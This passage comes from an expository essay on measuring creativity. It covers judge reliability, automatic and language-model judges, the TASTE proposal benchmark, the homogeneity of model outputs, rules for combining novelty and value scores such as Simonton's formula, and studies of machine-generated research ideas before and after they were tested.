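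Averaging several judges' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. If the average correlation between two judges is *r* and there are *k* judges, the reliability of their average score is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.4, three judges give a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and ten give 4/4.6 = 0.87. Many researchers ask for at least 0.7. Ten judges can therefore produce a reliable average even though any two of them often disagree, so a study that reports only the reliability of the average may make the judges seem to agree more than they do.

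Agreement also doesn't show that the judges are right. A panel of concert-goers in 1910 might have agreed closely that Schoenberg's new pieces were worthless. The technique leaves the meaning of "creative" to the judges, so it can't settle whether creativity depends on usefulness or on being good of its kind. A researcher who has chosen a definition should ask judges about each part of it separately.

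The reliability of human ratings also limits how closely any other measure can correlate with them. If the average of three judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, even a perfect measure of what the judges have in common would correlate with that average at only about 0.82, the square root of 0.67. A low correlation between a computer's scores and human ratings may therefore be partly due to unreliable ratings.

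### Automatic measures of stories

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use measures that a computer can calculate. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* tests seven of these measures on 100 short stories by people, from the WritingPrompts collection, and 100 by five language models. Readers rated each story for creativity and ten related qualities, including originality, surprise and value, without knowing its source.

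Most correlations between the automatic measures and the readers' ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which gives high scores to text that overlaps little with existing writing, correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity and at no more than 0.11 with any other quality. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected the words of a text are to a language model, was a weak negative sign of quality, because readers tended to find less predictable stories less effective (−0.23). The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and how elaborate readers found the story.

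Noise in the readers' ratings may explain some of this weakness, but several of the measures would be poor tests of novelty anyway. One measures how much a story's sentences differ in meaning and another measures the variety of its vocabulary, but neither compares the story with other stories. A writer could raise the first score by changing topic in every sentence, and readers tended to give lower creativity ratings to stories that scored well on it.

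### Language models as judges

In the same experiment, readers and a language model both rated the stories. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the machine stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model gave every machine story the maximum score of 5 for creativity, originality, value and three other qualities. Its average creativity score for the human stories was 4.90.

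The lack of variation in the scores is a worse problem than the bias towards machine writing. An evaluator can correct for a judge who adds half a point to every machine story, but can't use identical scores to pick the most creative of the 100 machine stories.

The model did a little better with the human-written stories, because it gave them a wider range of scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.31 between the model's and the readers' orderings of these stories for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The readers' creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, surprise and value. The model's were most closely related to its elaboration ratings, so it may simply have been giving higher scores to more detailed stories.

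Models seem to be better judges of short practical ideas. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, 293 people produced 1,103 ideas for two workplace problems and for saving water. Three trained evaluators rated every idea using a version of Amabile's technique, though she would not have wanted researchers to train judges in what counts as creative. Six inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same ideas.

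The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the human average. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the models and the people would agree about two-thirds of the time on which of two randomly chosen ideas was more creative. That is good enough to remove some of the weakest ideas from a long list, but not to choose the best one. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 for Claude and Gemini to 0.52 for GPT.

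An earlier part of the study may explain why they differed. Each model rated the importance of 26 standards people use to judge creativity. GPT and Grok rated 20 as important, DeepSeek and ERNIE 14 each, Claude 12 and Gemini 11. The models that rated more standards as important agreed more closely with people. With only six models, this could be a coincidence, and the models may not apply the standards they rate as important when they judge creativity. All six gave the most weight to novelty and little to a product's brand, popularity or fashionability.

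In the last part, an experiment with 1,195 participants used 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Adding information about a product's social standing, market or reputation changed people's creativity ratings significantly, but the models' ratings hardly moved. This counts against the models only if the aim is to predict people's ratings. A prestigious brand doesn't make a product newer, so an evaluator who defines creativity by novelty and effectiveness might prefer a judge that ignores the brand.

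A judge's severity can also depend on the wording of its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise research proposals that experts consider unsound. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. The standard prompt made the model nearly useless as a filter, but a test using only sound proposals would not have revealed this.

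### TASTE

Judging research proposals is hard for people too. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to test defences against attacks that look nothing like those in existing tests. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged the proposals.

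Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone, and then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Because discussion breaks Amabile's rule that judges should work independently, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the pair she had not talked to.

Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion seemed to help only when a researcher reported strong confidence, which was true of fewer than one comparison in five. For these, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, the increase could easily be due to chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread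 the proposal.

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. This figure covers only the pairs that are easiest to tell apart, and each "correct" answer is one person's opinion, but people often quote it as the level of human experts.

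Nineteen models took the test and scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 first. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of nineteen models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's lead is therefore weak evidence that it can judge proposals at all. Its improvement from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer is slightly better evidence.

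Two biases explain some of the errors. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it was right on only four of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

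Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Even the lowest score, about 41%, could reflect a consistent bias towards the wrong feature, or bad luck on such a small test, rather than a total lack of knowledge about research.

The test may also have been unfair to all participants. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, plus an hour to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model's poor score may therefore reflect how hard it is to agree on untested proposals as much as it reflects the model's judgment.

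### Ideas that are original one at a time

Even a perfect judge who scores ideas one by one can miss a serious lack of originality. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a language model for a story premise, and each gets a lighthouse keeper who receives letters from the sea. If no earlier story has this premise, each reader may be impressed, but an editor who receives all 1,000 will not be. In the terms of the canteen example, every premise might be at a distance of 1 from everything in the reference set and 0 from the other 999 premises.

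An early experiment found a milder version of this effect in stories written by people with help from AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no help. Other people rated the stories from the five-idea group about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those written without help. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, but stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another.

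Using several different models doesn't necessarily make the ideas more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. The settings allowed a good deal of randomness, so the answers weren't similar just because the models always chose the most probable word.

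*Creative Priming* defines the creativity of a system separately from that of a response. A response is creative if it is good and differs from the reference set. A system is creative if it reliably produces such responses and they also differ from one another. To measure a system's creativity, one first removes the responses that are poor or too similar to the reference set, since nonsense would otherwise add to the variety, and then measures the variety of the rest.

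Variety and distance from the reference set should also be measured separately. If a model that usually compares time to a river starts comparing it to a stream, a flood and a waterfall, its answers have become more varied, but they still centre on the same idea. If it compares time to rust in every answer, its answers have moved away from the old idea but are no more varied.

Rewarding a model for a creative answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer. *Creative Priming* tries to avoid this by training a second model to write short guidance for each prompt, while leaving the answering model unchanged. The second model receives a reward when its guidance leads to good, unfamiliar and varied answers. With this method, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers to each prompt were good, new relative to the reference set and distinct from one another. Two methods that trained the answering model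 directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other two methods rewarded quality and variety but not distance from the reference set, which the final count also required. The quality scores came from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, so they could share some of the faults of other model judges. More impressively, the guidance also worked on four commercial models not used in the training. With it, they produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality scores.

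The variety of a model's answers matters even to someone choosing a single idea. If a laboratory takes its next project from a widely used model, other laboratories may be getting the same suggestion around the same time, and none of these proposals will be in the published record yet. An evaluator can look for such duplicates by asking several models the same question many times and adding their answers to the reference set.

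## Combining the criteria into one verdict

After scoring a set of ideas for novelty and value, an evaluator has to turn each pair of scores into a decision. She can average the two scores, multiply them, drop ideas below a minimum value score and rank the rest by novelty, or keep every idea that no other idea beats on both scores. These rules give different answers even in simple cases.

### Four rules applied to four items

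Suppose novelty and value are each scored from 0 to 1. A random string of letters scores 1 for novelty and 0 for value, while a good copy of an umbrella scores high for value and 0 for novelty. Idea A scores fairly well on both, and idea B is newer but less valuable.

| Item | Novelty | Value | Average | Product | Minimum value of 0.5, then novelty | Unbeaten on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
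| Random string | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Fails | Kept |
| Umbrella copy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | Second | Kept |
| Idea A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | First | Kept |
| Idea B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.36 | Fails | Kept |

Averaging puts the random string above the umbrella and not far below idea A, because high novelty makes up for a complete lack of value. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton gives the example of an aeroplane built entirely of cinder blocks, which would be highly original but could not fly. Reinventing the wheel today would also earn a respectable average, for usefulness alone.

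Multiplying avoids this problem because a zero on either criterion makes the product zero. It also gives A and B the same score, but only because it weights novelty and value equally. Kim and Runco allow for unequal weights by raising each score to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. If value has a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.9^0.3 × 0.4^0.7, or about 0.51. With the weights reversed, A still scores 0.6 but B rises to 0.71, so which idea ranks higher depends on the weights.

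Kim and Runco also object that the plain product gives an idea scoring 0.5 on both counts a total of only 0.25. With equal weights, their formula is the square root of the product, so the same idea gets 0.5. Taking the square root makes the totals easier to read but never changes the order of the ideas, so a laboratory looking for the best proposal would still choose the same one.

With a minimum value of 0.5, idea B fails. Rejecting it is right if nobody could use an idea with a value below 0.5, but not if the evaluator chose 0.5 only because it is the middle of the scale. If a judge rated B's value 0.1 higher, B would move from rejection to first place. The minimum in the word-association test described earlier was better justified because it was based on a comparison with random words. The rule also needs a minimum for novelty, because the umbrella copy passes and would win without A.

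Keeping every idea that no other idea beats on both novelty and value leaves all four on the list. The random string stays because nothing is newer, and the umbrella stays because nothing is more valuable. The rule would remove an idea that scored 0.5 for novelty and 0.3 for value, since A and B each beat it on both scores. This makes it a good way to shorten a list without deciding how much novelty is worth, but only after minimum scores have removed the extremes, and someone still has to choose between A and B.

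### Simonton's formula and the patent test

The American patent tests of novelty, usefulness and non-obviousness lead to a yes-or-no decision, and examiners judge the last by what a person with "ordinary skill in the art" would find obvious. Simonton turned the three tests into quantities from 0 to 1 and multiplied them:

C = N × U × S

Here C is creativity, N novelty, U utility and S surprise, his word for non-obviousness. An idea reaches the maximum only if all three scores are at their highest, but it gets zero if any one of them is zero. The answer to a multiplication problem is useful but neither new nor surprising, while the "word salad" of some people with schizophrenia is new and surprising but useless. Ideas with different combinations of scores can also be equally creative. Scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 give 0.25, as do scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

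The surprise term is meant to exclude ideas that an expert could reach by routine. Simonton compares two explanations of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity lead to the same equations, so he counts them as equally novel and useful. But the contraction kept the ether and the rest of classical physics, whereas Einstein started from principles that challenged them, so only relativity was very surprising. The example is not entirely convincing, because if novelty covers ideas as well as equations, relativity was also more novel, and novelty and usefulness would be enough to tell the two apart.

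His other example works better. In the 1870s, two inventors in California, Hesse and Pelton, independently designed the same water wheel for gold mining. Hesse saw it as a fairly obvious extension of an earlier invention and did not apply for a patent. Pelton had a different starting point and got the idea after he happened to see water splashing. The wheels were equally useful and both men thought their designs were new, but only Pelton was surprised. Surprise therefore depends on the inventor, which departs from the patent analogy. A patent examiner would ask whether a competent engineer would have found the wheel obvious, and the answer would be the same for both men.

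Simonton also wrote the formula in terms of what a person knows beforehand. The 2012 article gives this version as an approximation, and the later lecture slides *What is a creative idea?* make it the definition of personal creativity:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

The probability that the person will think of the idea at the outset is *p*, so 1 − *p* measures originality. The idea's final utility is *u*. The degree to which she already knows that the idea will work is *v*, so 1 − *v* measures surprise. The slides suggest that the formula splits novelty into originality and surprise. Suppose an engineer had a 10% chance of thinking of a design that turns out to have a utility of 0.8. If she had only a hunch that it would work (*v* = 0.3), her idea scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. If she was already fairly sure (*v* = 0.8), it scores 0.14. Solving an equation with the quadratic formula scores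 zero, even if she rarely thinks of doing so, because she already knows it will work (*v* = 1).

Simonton concludes that creative people have to proceed by trial and error, as the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960. If nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, someone has to try them. The conclusion follows from the formula only because the formula already requires that an idea's utility be unknown, so it is not independent evidence about how people think.

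The formula oddly favors untested proposals that informed readers think are as likely to fail as to succeed. Before the experiment, the best estimate of a proposal's utility is usually the expectation that it will work, so *u* and *v* are equal. Apart from originality, the score is then *v*(1 − *v*), which is highest when *v* is 0.5. A proposal with a 90% chance of success would score no better than one with a 10% chance. This scoring may suit a laboratory that wants to learn as much as possible, but not a hospital that needs a reliable way to schedule operations.

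The thief who tries all million combinations of a safe is a problem for this formula, as he was for Yudkowsky's. Each combination has a one-in-a-million chance of coming to mind first and the same chance of working, so the one that opens the safe scores 0.999998. The formula scores the combination, not the method, so it would not help Simonton to say that trying every combination is an obvious method.

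Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) define surprise differently, as the change in an idea's perceived utility once its consequences are known. An idea that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 has a surprise of 0.6, and one that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 changes by the same amount. Their measure therefore also captures what people learn when a promising idea fails, although Simonton's formula would give that idea a low score because its final utility is low.

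Simonton's slides also use multiplication to explain why highly creative ideas are rare. In a simulation, he gave 10,000 imaginary ideas random values for *p*, *u* and *v*. If the values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 3% of the products exceed 0.5, compared with half of the averages. But the 3% depends on the scale. Taking the cube root of each product would keep the ideas in the same order and put about 34% of them above 0.5.

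### Scores with no natural zero

Multiplying scores makes sense only if zero means the quality is absent, as it does for length or weight. Simonton says his formula needs such scales, but most ratings don't use them.

Multiplying novelty by usefulness can rank the same ideas differently depending on where the rating scale starts. Suppose judges rate ideas from 1 to 7. A kettle made of ice gets 7 for novelty and 1 for usefulness, while a kettle with a slightly longer cord gets 2 and 3. The ice kettle ranks higher, with a product of 7 against 6. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same opinions would give the ice kettle 6 and 0 and the other kettle 1 and 2. The products would be 0 and 2, so the ice kettle would rank lower.

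Standardised ratings are even less suitable for multiplying, because zero means average for that judge and about half the scores are negative. An idea one unit below average for both novelty and usefulness would get −1 × −1 = 1, the same score as an idea one unit above average for both. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make language models more original, sensibly averaged such ratings instead. But one of its highest-rated answers was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages. This scored 1.12 for originality, 1.32 for surprise and −0.42 for utility, an average of 0.67. People who prefer multiplication object to averaging because it lets high originality and surprise make up for below-average usefulness, as they did here.

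Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, multiply newness, value and surprise, each raised to a power that sets its weight. Like Simonton, they reject adding the three because an object could then count as creative without having all three.

They tested the formula on chess moves, using a chess engine's evaluation of the game as the value of each move. That number is positive when White is ahead, negative when Black is ahead, and zero when the game is even. If the formula used it unchanged, a brilliant move that rescued a lost position and forced a draw would have no value and therefore no creativity.

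The formula did somewhat better than chance. Given one move that expert commentators had described as creative and one they had not, its better version would rank the creative move higher about 64% of the time. But Yang and Tuzhilin didn't compare multiplying with adding on the same moves, so the result doesn't show that multiplying is better.

Some measures have a natural zero. If novelty is the distance from the nearest earlier idea, a score of zero means an exact copy. If the value of a change to a program is the time it saves, zero means no improvement, but a change that slows the program down would have a negative value. It is much harder to say what zero value would mean for a poem.

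Even a genuine zero can have too much influence. Kim and Runco suggest reducing the weight of utility to almost nothing in the fine arts. If that weight is 0.01, a completely original work scores 0.95 when its utility is 0.01, but 0 when its utility is 0. No judge could reliably distinguish those two levels of utility.

Each new criterion adds another way to score zero. Kim and Runco allow evaluators to include intentionality, and say that anything produced purely by AI would score zero on it and therefore zero overall. That result depends entirely on their view of machines, not on the ideas being judged, so an evaluator who is undecided about whether machines can have intentions should leave intentionality out.

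With several judges, the order of the calculations also matters. Suppose one judge gives an idea 1 for novelty and 0 for value, and another gives it 0 and 1. Multiplying each judge's scores and then averaging the products, as Simonton's slides do, gives 0. Averaging first and then multiplying gives 0.25, although neither judge thought the idea was both new and valuable.

The other rules require less of the scales. Adding a constant to every novelty score doesn't change the order of the averages, but stretching the novelty scale relative to the value scale can. Ranking ideas by novelty once they meet a minimum, or keeping the unbeaten ideas, requires only that judges can order ideas on each criterion and tell which ones meet any minimum.

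### How people weigh novelty and usefulness

People can also rate creativity directly, so researchers can estimate how much each criterion contributes. *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?* (Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 1,500 people completed a verbal and a drawing task and 18 judges rated their answers for novelty, usefulness or creativity. Novelty had a weight of 0.75 to 0.81, and usefulness 0.26 to 0.32. A weight of 0.75 means that if two ideas were equally useful but one was rated a standard deviation higher in novelty, that idea tended to be rated three-quarters of a standard deviation higher in creativity.

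Usefulness predicted creativity only among highly novel ideas. Multiplying novelty by usefulness would produce a similar pattern, because an extra 0.1 for usefulness adds 0.09 to the product when novelty is 0.9 but only 0.01 when novelty is 0.1. In an average, the extra 0.1 would add the same amount at any level of novelty. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) defines creativity as novelty times quality and points out that differences in quality therefore count for more where novelty is higher.

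A later study, *Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022), found a different pattern. It analysed ratings from 112 people, who judged 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe and ten real proposals for reviving declining cities. For the household objects, the average weights were 0.48 for novelty and 0.08 for usefulness. A second analysis put the weight of usefulness at about −0.1, so usefulness evidently mattered very little. For the city proposals, the weights were 0.38 for novelty and 0.24 for usefulness. People seem to care more about usefulness when somebody might carry out the idea.

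For the household objects, usefulness again had a more favourable effect on creativity ratings when novelty was high. But it lowered the ratings of common uses and made no difference to those of novel ones. If people multiplied novelty by usefulness, usefulness would have little effect on the ratings of common uses and would raise those of novel ones. For the city proposals, the effect of usefulness did not clearly depend on novelty. There were only ten proposals, so this is weak evidence against multiplication, but it gives no reason to think that people multiply in general.

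The weights also varied between raters. People who scored higher on openness to experience gave slightly more weight to novelty when judging household objects, but to usefulness when judging city proposals. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues also cite a qualitative study in which people judging scientific ideas treated novelty and usefulness as equally important. By contrast, *Creativity of products as meant by ordinary people*, an experiment with eight products and more than 70 participants, found that novelty was the main predictor of creativity and usefulness a minor one.

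Creativity may still require usefulness, because a necessary condition can have a weight near zero if almost everything in the sample meets it. Fires need oxygen, but differences in oxygen between ordinary rooms hardly help to predict which of them will burn. Similarly, most suggested uses for a shoe work at least a little. A better test would include many new but completely useless ideas and ask people whether they are creative. The studies do show that an evaluator who multiplies with equal weights does not reproduce ordinary judgments of uses for household objects, but that is a problem only if the evaluator aims to reproduce them.

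More novelty may not always make an idea seem more creative either. In research described by Columbia Business School, Olivier Toubia and colleagues measured how familiar the combinations of ingredients in an idea were. In an omelette, eggs and cheese are a familiar pair, and eggs and mint are a less familiar one. An omelette with all three mixes familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and people rated ideas with a good balance of the two as the most creative. Perhaps the familiar pairs reassured them that the idea would work. If so, the finding is compatible with all four rules, because the strangest ideas would lose value as they gained novelty.

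### The trade-off between novelty and usefulness

People tend to keep what works, so departing from it often makes things worse. Lav Varshney's *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) describes a related limit on ideas that combine existing elements, as a recipe combines ingredients. Roughly, the higher the quality required, the less novelty is possible, however good the system that produces the ideas. The limit resembles a result in information theory about how much information a channel can carry with a given amount of a resource such as transmission power. The University of Illinois compares the project to thermodynamics, which sets limits for energy systems, and says it covers both people and machines.

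Varshney's result is closest to the one in information theory when novelty is measured as "Bayesian surprise", or how much a new item changes the distribution of the existing set. Suppose a cookbook has ten soups, nine with tomato and one with mint. Adding another mint soup raises the share of mint from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11, a surprise of about 0.044 bits. If the book had 100 soups in the same proportions, adding one mint soup would produce about 70 times less surprise. This illustrates why the limit depends on how mature a field is.

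It also shows how much the result depends on the measure. Yang and Tuzhilin avoid measures of this type because a single new object hardly changes a large body of knowledge. By contrast, adding more copies of the same recipes to the book would not shrink a new soup's distance from the nearest existing one.

Novelty and usefulness can increase together, even though there is a limit on the best possible ideas. Most existing things are well short of that limit, so someone may still invent an umbrella that is both newer and better than the ordinary kind.

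In *CreativityNeuro*, six small language models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, and people rated the answers. The more original or surprising an answer was, the less useful people tended to find it, with correlations of −0.49 for originality and −0.64 for surprise. Schapiro and colleagues then strengthened the connections inside each model that seemed to matter most for creative prompts. On average, this raised originality by 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but lowered utility.

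They also checked whether the change had produced better combinations or merely exchanged usefulness for novelty. Their measure, the hypervolume, is the size of the region of possible scores that the unbeaten answers match or exceed. It grew by 15.2%, but an increase that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

These correlations may partly reflect which ideas the models wrote down. If the models seldom gave answers that were both dull and useless, novelty and usefulness would tend to be negatively correlated among the answers they gave, even if the two were unrelated among all possible ideas. The relationship also varies between fields. For the chess moves in Yang and Tuzhilin's study, value had a correlation of only −0.15 with newness and −0.03 with surprise.

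A definition of creativity can require both novelty and usefulness even when the two are negatively correlated. Fast cars tend to use more fuel, but a buyer can still insist on one that is both fast and economical and expect fewer choices. If novel ideas were reliably useful, a separate usefulness requirement would hardly be needed. The correlation also can't show that usefulness is necessary for creativity, because someone who defined creativity as novelty alone would expect the same correlation.

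The choice of rule matters most when the criteria conflict. Suppose that for each of the best available ideas, the novelty and value scores add up to 1. Averaging gives them all 0.5, even a worthless idea with a novelty of 1 and an exact copy with a value of 1. Multiplying favours the idea that scores 0.5 on each. Choosing the most novel idea with a value of at least 0.7 selects the one that scores 0.3 for novelty and 0.7 for value. The remaining rule keeps all the ideas, because none beats another on both criteria.

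It is usually best to set minimum scores that reflect a real need before seeing the ideas, and then to remove any idea that scores lower than another on both criteria. Someone who knows how much risk the project can take should choose from the rest. A hospital would probably prefer idea A, while a laboratory that can tolerate several failures might try idea B. The evaluator should publish the separate scores so that people with other priorities can choose differently.

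## Applying the criteria to machine-generated research ideas and discoveries

A laboratory that picks a risky proposal over a safe one relies on scores that people gave before anyone had tried either. To test how far such scores can be trusted, a group at Stanford University had experts score research ideas from people and from a language model, then had other researchers carry them out.

### Ideas scored before anyone had tried them

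In the first experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) asked 49 specialists in language processing to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. They could choose from seven topics, such as coding, mathematics and reducing social bias. Each had ten days and received $300, and the five best ideas earned another $1,000 each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, wrote ideas on the same topics from the same instructions.

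A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and Si checked that this had not changed the content of the human ones. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and machine ideas apart were right half the time. Finally, 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

The model produced 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. A program ranked these and submitted the best. Si also selected 49 ideas by hand, 17 of which the program had also chosen. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

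| Score | Human ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by program | Model's ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the analysis treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Feasibility and expected effectiveness did not clearly differ.

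The comparison somewhat favored the model. Choosing 49 ideas from about 1,400 distinct ones amounts to nearly 5 bits of selection, if the ranking was any good. It may not have been, because although the program could usually distinguish accepted conference papers from rejected ones, its judgments of these ideas matched the reviewers' only 53% of the time. Most of the human writers thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the experiment compared a selection of the model's ideas with fairly typical human ones. That is a sensible comparison for a laboratory that can generate thousands of proposals cheaply, but it doesn't show that the model's ideas were more original than a good researcher's best ideas.

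The reviewers had no common reference set either. Each judged novelty against whatever they knew or could find, and 80 of the reviews linked to an existing paper to show that an idea was not new. Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top and bottom. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for conference papers, which report results. *TASTE* later found similarly low agreement about untested proposals in AI safety.

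Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore score highly even if the reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

### The same ideas after testing

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the resulting short papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

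| Score | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after | 24 model ideas, before | 24 model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between one and two points on every score. The human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the others. The difference between the two groups' changes was significant on all four scores.

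After testing, the human ideas had higher average scores. The difference was not significant when each idea counted once, but it was significant on every measure except novelty when each review counted separately. The second analysis is less trustworthy because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether people or models have better ideas. The model's advantage had clearly disappeared, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

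Some of the fall may be due to luck in which ideas the researchers carried out. For expected effectiveness, reviewers had given these 24 model ideas 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas, and the 19 human ideas 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. If those differences were only noise, new reviewers would tend to score the model's ideas about 0.5 lower and the human ones about 0.3 higher, even if they learned nothing from the tests. Together that is 0.8 points, less than half of the 1.83 points by which the model's ideas fell further than the human ones. The researchers also spent less time on the model's ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers found the code equally good and equally faithful to the proposals in both groups.

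The reviewers' comments give a better explanation. Before testing, they often assumed a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said everything depended on the experiments. After testing, reviewers could see that a method barely improved on a simple prompt, cost too much to run, or had been compared only with weak alternatives.

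The model was also worse at planning experiments that people could afford. Six of its ideas called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these ideas proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers. A reviewer had praised that part of the proposal, and a later reviewer complained that it was missing. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions, so these replacements explain only a little of the fall.

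The fall in novelty is odd, because the methods had not changed. If other researchers had published similar ideas in the meantime, the human ideas should have lost novelty as well. Perhaps the model's proposals sounded newer than they were, and reviewers recognised the methods only when they saw them working. Disappointing results may also have made the ideas seem less new. An evaluator who wants separate scores for novelty and value can avoid this effect by asking people to judge novelty without seeing the results.

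The experiment also complicates the advice to judge an untested proposal by whether an informed reader would give it a reasonable chance of success. An informed reader should know how earlier proposals from the same source turned out. If reviewers scored another idea from the same program 6 for expected effectiveness, a forecast of about 4 would be more realistic. Reviewers who don't know the source can't make this correction, so the evaluator has to make it after the blind scores are in. The correction also applies only to the system it was measured on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and the gap between expected and actual effectiveness may be different for current models.

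### Models that test their own ideas

Current models can often test their ideas immediately by running the experiments themselves. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* used a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent repeatedly changes a program that trains a small language model. The agent keeps a change only if it lowers the trained model's prediction error. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, each made 100 changes.

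The study defines value as the share of changes that the agent kept. It measures novelty in three ways:

- **Exact novelty** is the share of changes that the model had not tried before in the same run. Two changes count as the same if they set the same variables to the same values.
- **Variable-level novelty** is the share of changes to a variable, or combination of variables, that the model had not altered before.
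- **"H-Novelty"**, named after Boden's historical novelty, is the share of changes that the model did not explicitly base on a particular paper, project or other source in its written reasoning.

Suppose an agent sets the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, to 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.03. All three changes have exact novelty, but only the first has variable-level novelty.

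The models kept between 22% and 28% of their changes. Exact novelty was high, from 84% to 96%, which is unsurprising because a slightly different number is enough to count as novel. Variable-level novelty ranged more widely, from 22% for GPT-5.5 to 48% for Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of successful changes, but it changed the same variables as in its previous attempt 64 times, including 13 times in a row.

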